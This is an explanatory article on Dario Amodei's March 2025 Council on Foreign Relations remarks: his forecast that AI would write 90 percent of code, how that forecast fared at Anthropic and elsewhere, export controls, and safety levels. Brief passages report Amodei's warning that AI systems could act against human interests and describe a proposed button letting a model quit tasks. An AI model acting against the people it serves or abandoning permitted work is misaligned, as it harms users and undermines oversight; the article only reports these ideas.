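# Dario Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations (March 2025): AI-written code, China and export controls

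## The March 2025 conversation and the forecast behind it

On the evening of 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, answered questions at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. He said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. He also called export controls, the US rules that ban or require a licence for selling advanced AI chips to certain countries, the most important US policy for national security.

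Michael Froman, the Council's president, planned to interview Amodei for about half an hour and then take questions from the audience. He said there were about 150 people in the hall and 350 online. The Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, ends with a notice that it is uncorrected. The visible errors are harmless, such as "bag acting" where Froman must have said "bad acting", but even a small error could matter in the wording of a forecast.

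Anthropic makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and it listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to *The making of Anthropic*. Amodei had been vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues who became his co-founders. By his account, OpenAI's leaders mostly agreed that larger models would keep getting better, but the group doubted that those leaders took seriously how hard the models are to predict and control, and how people, companies and states can misuse them. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he was blunter and cited distrust and dishonesty.

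Froman raised the cynical view that "mission first" is marketing. Amodei responded with examples of sacrifices Anthropic had made for its mission. He said the company had funded research into the inner workings of models for years before it had any commercial value, and had held back the first Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out. He also said Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules tying stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. GovAI agrees in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was first, and dates the policy to September 2023.

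### Scaling laws and compute

Amodei traced both the company and his forecast to an observation he and his colleagues made around 2019. When they trained fairly simple algorithms with more data and more compute, which is the computing power used to train and run AI models and comes mainly from specialised chips, the models improved at all kinds of cognitive tasks. The improvement was regular enough for the researchers to predict the next step, and these regularities are called scaling laws. The group first measured them on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, about the size of an academic grant, and forecast that they would hold at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion.

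In early 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that performance on mathematics contests is log-linear in the length of training. In symbols, score ≈ a + b log T, where T is the amount of training and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Each tenfold increase in T then adds about the same number of points. This explains the sums of money involved, because a company that wants steady gains has to keep multiplying its training and, without cheaper methods, its spending.

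In a 2017 memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", Amodei argued that seven things matter far more than clever new methods: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working at very large scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable.

A scaling law relates inputs to a measured score, but it does not by itself identify the score at which a model can do a Nobel laureate's work or a month of office work. Predicting that from the curve takes judgement, and Amodei's main argument for trusting his judgement was his track record.

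### A country of geniuses in two to four years

Amodei told Froman that in 2019 models could barely produce a coherent paragraph. He and others predicted then that within five years models would bring in billions of dollars, help people write code and hold a conversation much as a person does. Those things had happened, he said, despite objections he called "unprincipled". If the same trends continued for "another two years, three years, maybe four years", models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields. They could do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take days, weeks or months, though the physical world would still limit them. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Counted from the March 2025 conversation, his forecast covers March 2027 to March 2029.

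Amodei put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". It isn't quite clear what the other 20 or 30 percent covers. The alternative he described was that progress stops, immediately or within months, and people laugh at him for ten years. He didn't describe the geniuses arriving later, say in 2032, which seems at least as natural a way for the forecast to fail.

Anthropic gave earlier dates in its documents from the same period. In its submission to the White House, dated four days before the event, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its web summary of that submission, Anthropic went further and said it expected them in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei was more cautious in person than Anthropic was in either document. A year later he told Patel that he put the chance of reaching the country of geniuses within ten years at 90 percent. That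 figure is higher, but it covers a far longer period, so it doesn't show that he had become more confident.

Much of the rest of the discussion depended on this forecast, as Amodei acknowledged. Louise Shelley, who studies illicit trade at George Mason University, asked why chip smuggling wasn't on her field's agenda. He replied that if his world view was correct, governments should worry more about smuggled GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used for most AI work) than about smuggled guns or fentanyl. Otherwise he was, in his earlier words, "high on my own supply".

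Cam Kerry of the Brookings Institution raised a possible problem for the forecast, that developers would run out of data around 2030. Amodei said he would have ranked that among the top three obstacles a year or two before, but he now thought reasoning models had largely dealt with it. These models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and developers then train them on that reasoning, so they need less outside text. The method had so far worked mostly in mathematics and programming, though he expected it to spread. Even if data did run out in 2030, two or three more years of progress might already have brought models to the genius level.

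Froman asked for the top three things that could now stall AI progress. Amodei's first was an interruption to the supply of GPUs, for instance through a military conflict over the "small, disputed territory" where they are made. He meant Taiwan, which he named in the 2026 interview. His second was a stock market fall large enough to leave AI companies short of capital. A belief that the technology had stalled would then help to stall it. His third was that he and the field could be wrong about models learning from their own reasoning, because the method was narrower than it looked or because some insight was missing.

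Amodei later addressed that last risk, though he is not an independent source. He told Patel that Anthropic was seeing the same scaling in reinforcement learning, where developers reward a model for reaching a goal, as it had seen in the earlier stage of training on text, and that this held across a wide variety of tasks. Patel pointed out that nobody has published a scaling law for this kind of training, so outsiders cannot check the trend as they could for training on text. He also raised an objection he associated with the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that a system that learned the way people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data, compute and custom-built exercises to learn Excel. Amodei answered that the exercises are meant to give the model broad training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of text and generalised badly, but GPT-2 generalised much better after training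 on a wide range of internet text, and he expected the same pattern in reinforcement learning.

By then his remaining doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. He called it a little bit of uncertainty. The doubt is awkward because much of the work that wins Nobel Prizes is hard to check in this way.

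### The six proposals to the White House

Just before the audience's questions, Froman asked last about the plan Anthropic had just sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for a national AI action plan. Amodei described six proposals, three on security and three on opportunity, and five of them match the plan Anthropic submitted.

| Area | Amodei at the Council | Anthropic's submission of 6 March 2025 |
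|---|---|---|
| Security | Keep chip export controls in place | Tighten them and fund their enforcement |
| Security | Government testing of models for national security risks | The same, with the AI Safety Institute preserved |
| Security | Government help against industrial espionage | The same, through shared intelligence, faster clearances and new standards |
| Opportunity | Clear obstacles to AI-made cures, including in drug approval | No such proposal; rapid adoption of AI by federal agencies instead |
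| Opportunity | About 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2027 | The same target, with faster permits and transmission approvals |
| Opportunity | Measure AI's economic effects and prepare for disruption | The same, through new survey questions and a study of the tax base |

The conversation and the submission differ on medicine. Amodei said that regulation could decide whether AI's cures took five years or thirty to reach patients, and that current drug approval rules might not suit the pace he expected. The submission doesn't mention drug approval and covers health care mainly as a government service that AI could speed up, for example at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Amodei seems to have been drawing on his essay, where biology is the main hope.

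Amodei also put more emphasis on export controls than the written version did. While listing these proposals, he called the controls the most important national security policy in any area. In the written version, Anthropic put government testing first and the controls second, without ranking them above everything else. But the written requests were more specific. Anthropic asked the administration to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia could still sell to China, and to require anti-smuggling agreements from high-risk countries before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 US chips. It also wanted a lower limit on the size of orders that could go through without review under the diffusion rule, a January 2025 Biden administration rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to US chips. The limit was 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million.

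The 50-gigawatt power target rests on a projection that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. Several developers would need that much each, and running the finished models would take more. Amodei told the Council that 50 gigawatts was about what the US grid had added in 2024. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, put that amount at about 4 percent of total US grid capacity.

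A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to a copy of Anthropic's summary of the submission, wished the company had said that things could go badly wrong by accident, with no malicious person involved. The complaint has some force, because the document deals almost entirely with theft, misuse and foreign rivals. Its closest approach to the subject is a request for a study of security and control for highly autonomous models. Yet four days after the submission, Amodei said at the Council that AI systems acting against human interests could threaten all of humanity, and that nobody could safely assume the models would do what their designers wanted. When the White House published its plan, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the March submission, and continued to ask for strict export controls.

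### The third safety level and the quit button

Anthropic's scaling policy sorted models into AI safety levels, by analogy with the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. In March 2025 its models were at level two, but Amodei said of level three, "We may actually hit that this year." He explained that a level-three model could guide an unskilled person through steps towards a chemical, biological or radiological weapon that would otherwise require something like a PhD in virology. Without safeguards, the number of people capable of such harm might rise from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions.

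Ten weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level-three protections. Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025) dates the announcement to 22 May, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that it was the first release under that standard. The protections included filters that check requests and answers for weapons-related content in real time, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which make the model harder to steal. The safeguards therefore arrived within the year, but Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It applied them as a precaution, which its policy allowed. The levels are no longer central to that policy. Anthropic (2026) rewrote it in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July,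 puts the notes on them in an appendix.

Amodei made the other remark in reply to Carmem Domingues, an AI specialist in the audience. She asked why Anthropic had hired a researcher, Kyle Fish, to study whether AI models might deserve moral consideration, and whether it had an equivalent team for human welfare. Amodei answered only the first question. He thought that if a system does what people do and seems to have many of the same cognitive capacities, its makers should at least ask whether it has experiences. Anthropic was considering a button that a model could press to say "I quit this job". If a model pressed it often, that wouldn't prove the model suffered, but it might be a reason to look closer. He called the idea probably the craziest thing he had said so far, and within days Slashdot covered it under the headline *Anthropic CEO Floats Idea of Giving AI a 'Quit Job' Button*.

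Anthropic built something narrower. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), published on 15 August, announced that two models could end conversations in the company's consumer chat products. They could do so only as a last resort against persistent abuse or when a user asked, and never when someone might be at imminent risk of harm. The user can start a new chat straight away. The feature did not cover models doing dull or unpleasant work for business customers, which is closer to the case Amodei had described. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) later added rules on abusive behaviour towards its models, in effect since 12 November. The company told CBS News that these rules apply only to extreme cases of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose (*Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, 2026).

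Amodei made the coding prediction while answering a question about jobs. Froman had asked whether AI would leave people able to do much more or sitting on the sofa collecting a basic income, and Amodei used programming as an example because AI was making the most progress there. Export controls came up when Froman asked whether they had failed, given the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose new model had alarmed Washington a couple of months earlier.

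## What the 90 percent prediction said and how it was received

Amodei made two predictions about code and was surer of the first. He predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", saying, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He spoke on the evening of 10 March 2025, so that window ran from 10 June to 10 September. He then said that in twelve months, by 10 March 2026, we "may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

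Amodei gave no probability for either prediction. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tried to estimate one for the 90 percent prediction in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Someone who says three to six months probably has a median of about four and a half months, which puts the chance of success by the sixth month at around 65 percent. On that reading, Amodei should have expected about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

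According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Amodei began his answer about jobs by expressing "a fair amount of concern". He then cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that people gain by concentrating on what they are relatively best at. Even if AI wrote nearly all the code, he said, a programmer would still have to specify what the program should do, decide the overall design, make the new code work with other people's, and use common sense to judge whether the design was secure. He expected people to become more productive as long as AI was bad at these "small pieces".

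Amodei didn't expect that to last. He predicted that AI systems would eventually pick off "all those little islands", and that the same would happen in every industry. He gave no date. If AI took a random half of the jobs, he said, society would be telling half the population that they were useless, so he thought it would be better for AI to overtake everyone. Froman asked whether society would instead be telling everyone that they were useless.

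### Whose code, and which code

Amodei did not say whether "the code" in his 90 percent prediction meant code at Anthropic, at the companies that use its models, or everywhere. Just before the prediction he said "what we are finding", which suggests he was generalising from what he saw at work. But he then spoke of "the world" where AI writes the code, which sounds much broader. Whether the prediction came true can depend on which he meant. Writing in Fortune the following January, Kahn (2026) judged it largely true of Anthropic but not of code in general, because AI's share at most other businesses was 20 to 40 percent.

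The AI-written share also depends on which code is counted. Counting every line a model produces would include drafts that an engineer throws away a minute later. A stricter count includes only merged code, which is code accepted into a shared codebase, where colleagues can build on it or the company can release it. That would also exclude the code that models generate during their own training. Redwood Research thinks most people have something close to merged code in mind when they talk about how much an engineer has written. A count between these two includes all code that was useful to somebody, even short scripts that an engineer runs once, perhaps to plot a graph, and then deletes. Models write a lot of those scripts, so including them raises the AI-written share.

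The word "writing" is also ambiguous. An engineer might accept a suggested line, rewrite half of a model's draft, or describe a feature and never open the file. One programmer whose code was more than 90 percent AI-written compared the model to a more automated keyboard, because it mostly followed instructions under close supervision. Patel later took this further with the example of compilers, which translate a programmer's text into instructions a machine can run. Compilers already write all the lines in that sense, and programmers still have jobs.

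The forecast is more likely to be correct if it covers enthusiastic users, throwaway scripts and lightly edited drafts than if it covers merged code at an average company.

### Two worked examples

Settling the definitions still wouldn't tell us how many programmers a company needs. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week, and AI adds 9,000 lines that nobody would otherwise have written. The AI-written share is

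9,000 / (9,000 + 1,000) = 90 percent,

and AI has not displaced a single human line. The team may even have more work, since somebody has to check the other 9,000. Now suppose a second team needs only 1,000 lines a week in total, and AI writes 900 of them. Its AI-written share is also 90 percent, but its programmers write a tenth of what they used to.

The second example is about speed. Let p be the fraction of an engineer's time that goes on writing code, and r the fraction of that writing time that AI removes. The same work then takes (1 − p) + p(1 − r) of the original time, so

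speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p(1 − r)].

If writing code takes 30 percent of an engineer's time and AI removes nine tenths of that, the work goes 1 / (0.70 + 0.03), or about 1.37, times as fast. It would go ten times as fast only if the engineer spent all their time writing code.

Thirty percent is a reasonable figure for coding's share of software work. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) found that 21 developers at the software company SAP spent an average of about 29 percent of their working week writing code. Bain & Company's *Technology Report* puts writing and testing code at 25 to 35 percent of the time from first idea to product launch.

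Other estimates of the time developers spend coding are further apart. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024, who reported spending only about 11 percent of their week on coding, which would cut the speed-up to 1.11. But the survey listed debugging, refactoring and writing tests separately, and it coincided with a security push at the company. Some developers on Reddit, whom Shibu (2025) cites in *‘I Do Have a Fair Amount of Concern.’*, said instead that writing code was half their job or more. At exactly half, the speed-up is 1.82.

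Redwood Research guessed that if AI wrote 90 percent of the code at Anthropic, engineers would be less than twice as productive. A reader replied that a gain of less than fourfold would be surprising if the 90 percent referred to code committed to the company's repositories. By the formula above, a fourfold gain requires engineers to spend about 83 percent of their time writing code, well above any of these estimates.

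The formula is crude. If AI writes 90 percent of the lines, it may save much less than 90 percent of the writing time, because the remaining lines are probably the hard ones and people have to check the lines AI wrote. But AI can also speed up debugging, testing and documentation, and the formula leaves out those savings.

### Job-loss headlines and failing grades

The first press reports were mostly about jobs. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, wrote that the prediction "could kill thousands of jobs" in software development, but also mentioned the expected gain in productivity and the "islands" of work left to human programmers. Amodei's "may" was missing from the caption under his photograph, according to which AI would be writing all code by the same time next year. Shibu also wrote without qualification that AI would write "every line of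 code within the next year", then quoted Amodei's sentence with "may" in the next paragraph. In October, Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quoted the 90 percent forecast without its "I think".

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, disagreed with Amodei the day after the Council event. Fore reported that Krishna thought AI could write more like 20 to 30 percent of the code, though he didn't say by when. Krishna also expected the more productive companies to win market share and then make more products, which would be good for programmers.

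Readers on AI forums soon asked whether Amodei meant the volume of code or its value. One said that AI might already produce 90 percent of new images without having "solved art", and expected the same to happen with code. Another answered that "essentially all" of the code must include most of its value, even if the last 1 percent was unusually important. That doesn't follow, because if AI added 99,000 dispensable lines to a team's 1,000, it would be writing 99 percent of the code but very little of what the team needed.

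Assessments of the prediction after six months were unfavorable. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* took Amodei to mean that AI would write 90 percent of the code developers used to write, across the whole industry, and concluded that this hadn't happened. Its main evidence was that AI wrote more than 25 percent of new code at Google and around 30 percent at Microsoft. But ITPro dated the Google figure to November 2024 and the Microsoft figure to April 2025, both before the forecast window opened. Its conclusion was probably still right. ITPro also warned that companies selling coding tools have an interest in hyping them, and acknowledged that the share of AI-written code is hard to measure across industries.

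Reporters at The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the prediction. Its answer began "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)" and estimated, from various industry surveys, that AI wrote about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the gap between the two figures shows how much the result depends on which code is counted. Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the startup Julius AI, told the reporters he wouldn't be surprised if AI was writing, or at least drafting, 90 percent of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see, but he put the share much lower for the backend code that runs behind it. The column appeared in the week of the Google antitrust ruling of 2 September, a few days before the six months were up, though the remaining days would hardly have changed Claude's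 assessment.

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, marked the claim "False in the relevant sense" and rejected lines of code as a metric. A reader objected that lines are a natural way to measure the amount of code. The reply was that anyone can write a script that generates endless lines, so merged code at big technology companies would be a better test.

At least one sceptic had softened after twelve months. John Gruber had put the prediction in his calendar a year earlier, expecting to laugh at it. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), published on 13 March, he wrote that AI might well be generating 90 percent of new lines, and probably more. He still called Amodei's remarks "facile", because people were using AI to make apps, services and libraries that nobody would otherwise have written. Programmers might be writing about as many lines as a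 year before, while AI added perhaps ten times as much. This matches the first team in the worked example, where AI wrote 10/11 of the code, or 91 percent. Gruber was giving his impression and had no measurements.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei had given his own account a month earlier, in February 2026. He told Patel that models were almost there for software engineering, and Patel asked by what metric, since the number of lines AI writes is different from the gain in productivity. Amodei agreed. He said people had "repeatedly misunderstood" his predictions about code. The 90 percent had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but it was "a very weak criterion". People thought he had said that companies wouldn't need 90 percent of their software engineers, and the two claims were "worlds apart". He then laid out a scale from one to the other:

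1. Models write 90 percent of the code.
2. Models write 100 percent of the code.
3. Models do 90 percent of end-to-end software tasks, which are whole pieces of engineering work, including setup, testing and writing memos as well as code.
4. Models do 100 percent of the end-to-end tasks that engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

Amodei expected the fall in demand to come eventually. But he said engineers could keep their jobs by moving to higher-level work, such as managing, even after models had taken over all of today's tasks. He thought models would be able to do end-to-end coding in one or two years, which would be between February 2027 and February 2028.

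He also said that going from 90 to 100 percent AI-written code makes a big difference to productivity. In the worked example, it raises the speed-up only from 1.37 to 1.43. He could still be right if engineers who never have to touch the code can leave several models working at once, which the formula doesn't account for.

Patel also had doubts because, if AI was making programmers so much more productive, there ought to be a renaissance of new software, and he couldn't see one. Amodei answered that companies take time to adopt even a tool that is easy to install, because they have to change security permissions, get legal approval and rewrite old systems. A month later, Gruber thought the new software was already appearing, though neither he nor Patel had a count of it.

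The March 2025 wording supports Amodei on engineers. Right after the prediction, he said that programmers would still have work and would become more productive, and he put no date on AI taking over the rest. The later scale is a more detailed version of the same sequence. Still, he made the misreading easy. He gave the figure when asked about jobs, just after saying he was concerned, and he called the work left for programmers "small pieces". If writing code takes 30 percent of an engineer's time, those pieces are part of the other 70 percent.

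His defence also doesn't answer the main criticism. ITPro and The Information judged the prediction wrong because AI was writing far less than 90 percent of the code, and that judgment doesn't depend on whether engineers lose their jobs. "At least at some places" would be a better answer, but he didn't include that limit at the Council. He began adding it in autumn 2025, when he said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with.

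## How much code AI came to write

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025, when Claude Code came out as a research preview. Claude Code is an agent, meaning it can edit files and run code itself instead of only suggesting lines for an engineer to paste in. Amodei made his forecast within weeks of that release, so he was predicting a rise from a few percent to 90 percent in half a year.

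In September 2025, as the six months ran out, he said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". He added that people thought the prediction had failed because the company hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. His range is wide, since people would write 30 percent of the code at the low end and 10 percent at the high end.

The next month he told Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that this was the case on "many teams" but "not uniformly". Several news articles then gave 90 percent as the figure for the whole company.

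### Redwood Research's estimate of 50 percent

Redwood Research thought the company-wide average that October was much lower, around 50 percent of merged lines, and that only a minority of teams were near 90. It relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check the estimate. One employee had publicly claimed 90 percent for the whole company, which Redwood called "straightforwardly false".

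Redwood charitably read the prediction as a claim about Anthropic alone. It chose to count something close to merged code, for the kind of work that Anthropic's employees sometimes do or might have done without AI. A web page for browsing experiment results would count, even if nobody would have bothered to build it by hand, because an employee might build that kind of thing. Redwood thought the share would be closer to 90 percent than to 50 if one-off scripts were included.

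Redwood's test was fairly generous to Amodei, because any extra code that AI makes easy to produce raises AI's share. Redwood still expected AI to take 9 to 15 months to reach 90 percent, instead of Amodei's three to six. It guessed that it would have won a little over one "bit" from him if both had written down their probabilities. A forecaster wins one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster gave it. Redwood read Amodei as giving about a 35 percent chance of missing the six-month date, so a one-bit win corresponds to Redwood giving that outcome 70 percent.

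Redwood objected less to the wrong forecast than to what Amodei did afterwards. He had said "absolutely true", partly withdrawn it a moment later, and left reporters to repeat the first version. He had an incentive to do so, since the claim made his forecast look right and AI progress look fast. Redwood concluded that nobody should put much trust in his offhand remarks, even on a question this simple. It asked Anthropic to publish the share of code written by AI in a more formal document, such as the technical report that accompanies a new model, and to explain how it measured that share. Redwood worried more about Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, because the company would have the same incentive not to admit a mistake while the public relied on it for honest warnings about risk.

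The complaint seems fair, because Amodei passed up several chances to say that AI wrote well under 90 percent of the code merged across the company. Redwood granted that someone who read the whole exchange with Benioff could come away with a nearly correct picture, and it praised Amodei for making a prediction specific enough to check.

### From 80 to more than 90 percent

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, informally put the share of code written by AI at "pretty much 100%". This is hard to reconcile with the figure Anthropic published a few months later in an essay by Favaro and Clark, where the company stated that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code it was merging as of May. Stan (2026) covered the essay on 5 June in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*.

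Anthropic had now given a number and said what it counted, much as Redwood had asked. In a footnote, Favaro and Clark explain that the company's leaders had included scripts and experimental code in their estimates of 90 percent or more. That fits Redwood's guess about why the two counts differed so much, though the explanation came eight months after the Benioff interview.

They also call the 80 percent figure conservative. The system that attributes lines to Claude has gaps, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include some that ordinary software generated and no person typed. Suppose Claude gets credit for exactly 80 of every 100 merged lines. Of the other 20, let m be lines that Claude wrote but the system missed, and g be lines that ordinary software generated. Claude's share of the code that either a person or Claude wrote is then

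(80 + m) / (100 − g).

With m = 5 and g = 6, this is 85/94, or just over 90 percent. So Anthropic may already have passed 90 percent in May, but only if about half of the unattributed lines weren't human work. The essay doesn't give the sizes of the two groups.

The next figure came from the registration statement for Anthropic's share sale, which the company amended on 2 November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A Chinese financial news item, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026), reported that the amended document said Claude made more than 90 percent of contributions to the codebase in September. *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (TecStudio, 2026) describes the same figure as a share of code. A "contribution" could be a line or a whole change, so the September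 figure may not be directly comparable with the one for May. It still deserves more weight than anything Amodei said in an interview, because a company can be sued over false statements in a share prospectus.

Redwood's own forecast, counted from March 2025 as Amodei's was, ranged from December 2025 to June 2026. If the May figure left out so much of Claude's work that the true share was already 90 percent, Redwood was right, near the late end of its range. If not, Anthropic reached 90 percent between June and September, and Redwood's forecast was up to four months too early. Amodei's latest date was 10 September 2025, so his forecast was between eight months and a year too early.

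### Other companies and public code

Nobody publishes a measurement of how much of the software industry's code AI writes. The best independent estimate, by Daniotti and colleagues in the journal Science, covers only public code. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python. They estimated that AI was writing about 29 percent of the Python functions that American developers posted on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code. Their data stop at the end of 2024, before Amodei spoke, so they provide a baseline but are too early to test whether he was right.

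The shares ITPro cited for Google and Microsoft also predate the forecast window. Kahn's range of 20 to 40 percent for most other businesses is from January 2026, four months after the window closed, and is well below 90 percent.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave more recent figures in October 2026. Decrypt reported that AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. An engineer can steer a change without typing any of it, so a high share of AI-written code is weak evidence that the AI is working alone.

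The share outside the big laboratories appears to have risen quickly since then. GitHub recorded roughly one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, Anthropic notes, or about 14 billion a year. If people were still making a billion a year and AI agents made all the rest, agents would account for about 93 percent of commits. This estimate is very rough, because a commit can contain one line or thousands, ordinary automated tools make them too, and many may belong to projects that nobody else will ever use. Anthropic has also found that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025, but this doesn't show how much of their code the agents wrote.

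### More code and how much more software

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark write that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. They also report a March poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway, they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model they had, as they would without AI.

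Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold, partly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that developers judge their own speed badly. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are long out of date, and a follow-up with newer ones pointed towards a speed-up, although many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made the comparison less reliable.

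Even a threefold gain would be far more than the 1.43-fold speed-up in the worked example, where AI wrote all the code. Any gain above 1.43-fold has to come from AI helping with the rest of the job, such as debugging, testing and running experiments. Redwood's guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90 percent of the code therefore looks too low for 2026, though it was reasonable at the time. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic employees reported using Claude in 60 percent of their work and being about 50 percent more productive.

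Some of the additional code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were clearly useful, but without Claude the company would probably have lived with the errors, so it didn't save four years of an engineer's salary.

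Anthropic's amended filing later put code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to 金融界. If this is the same measure as the eightfold figure, it rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. Revenue rose 47 percent between those two quarters, by Rijo's figures. Revenue depends on much besides code, but it seems very unlikely that engineers became five times as useful in that time.

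The 45-fold figure also suggests that "more than 90 percent" is a loose lower limit. People wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code in 2024. An engineer who typed as much in 2026 would account for one line in 45, leaving Claude with about 98 percent. If Claude's share were 90 percent, the remaining code per engineer would be 4.5 times the 2024 total, and engineers who spend their days directing agents surely don't type that much. Either Claude's share of lines is well above 90 percent, or other software wrote much of the rest.

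Studies of other companies have found smaller increases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is mildly reassuring about quality but weaker evidence of added value, since developers ordered to double a number can usually find a way to do it.

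MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads hadn't kept pace. This supports Patel's doubt that AI had brought a renaissance of new software. Amodei answered that companies adopt new tools slowly. That might explain low use of AI, but it doesn't explain why releases grew so much less than code among developers already using it.

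### Fewer juniors, more engineers

Writing 90 percent of the code is only the first step on Amodei's February 2026 scale. Anthropic has measured something closer to the third step, which is doing whole tasks from start to finish. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported that Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development by August 2026, up from zero in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. Claude reached this share at about the time it began writing more than 90 percent of the code.

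Anthropic still needs engineers, but a smaller share of its technical hires are junior, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own records. Since early 2025, the junior share of technical hires had fallen from 27 to 9 percent, and the junior share of technical staff from 21 to 14 percent, according to figures quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). But the company also tripled in size. If its technical staff grew at about the same rate, the number of junior technical employees roughly doubled (3 × 14/21 = 2).

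In an April 2026 survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein thinks this is because junior staff mostly carry out well-defined tasks, which agents can now do. Managers were looking for judgment and the ability to work independently. He worries that if the industry stops hiring junior staff, it will eventually run out of senior staff.

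The study also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the adopters added much more code afterwards, and that people deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. Engineers chose when to adopt agents, though, so the keenest or most productive may have adopted them first. Some poor code could also survive because nobody has looked at it. By Hochstein's account of the study, an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in a 168-hour week.

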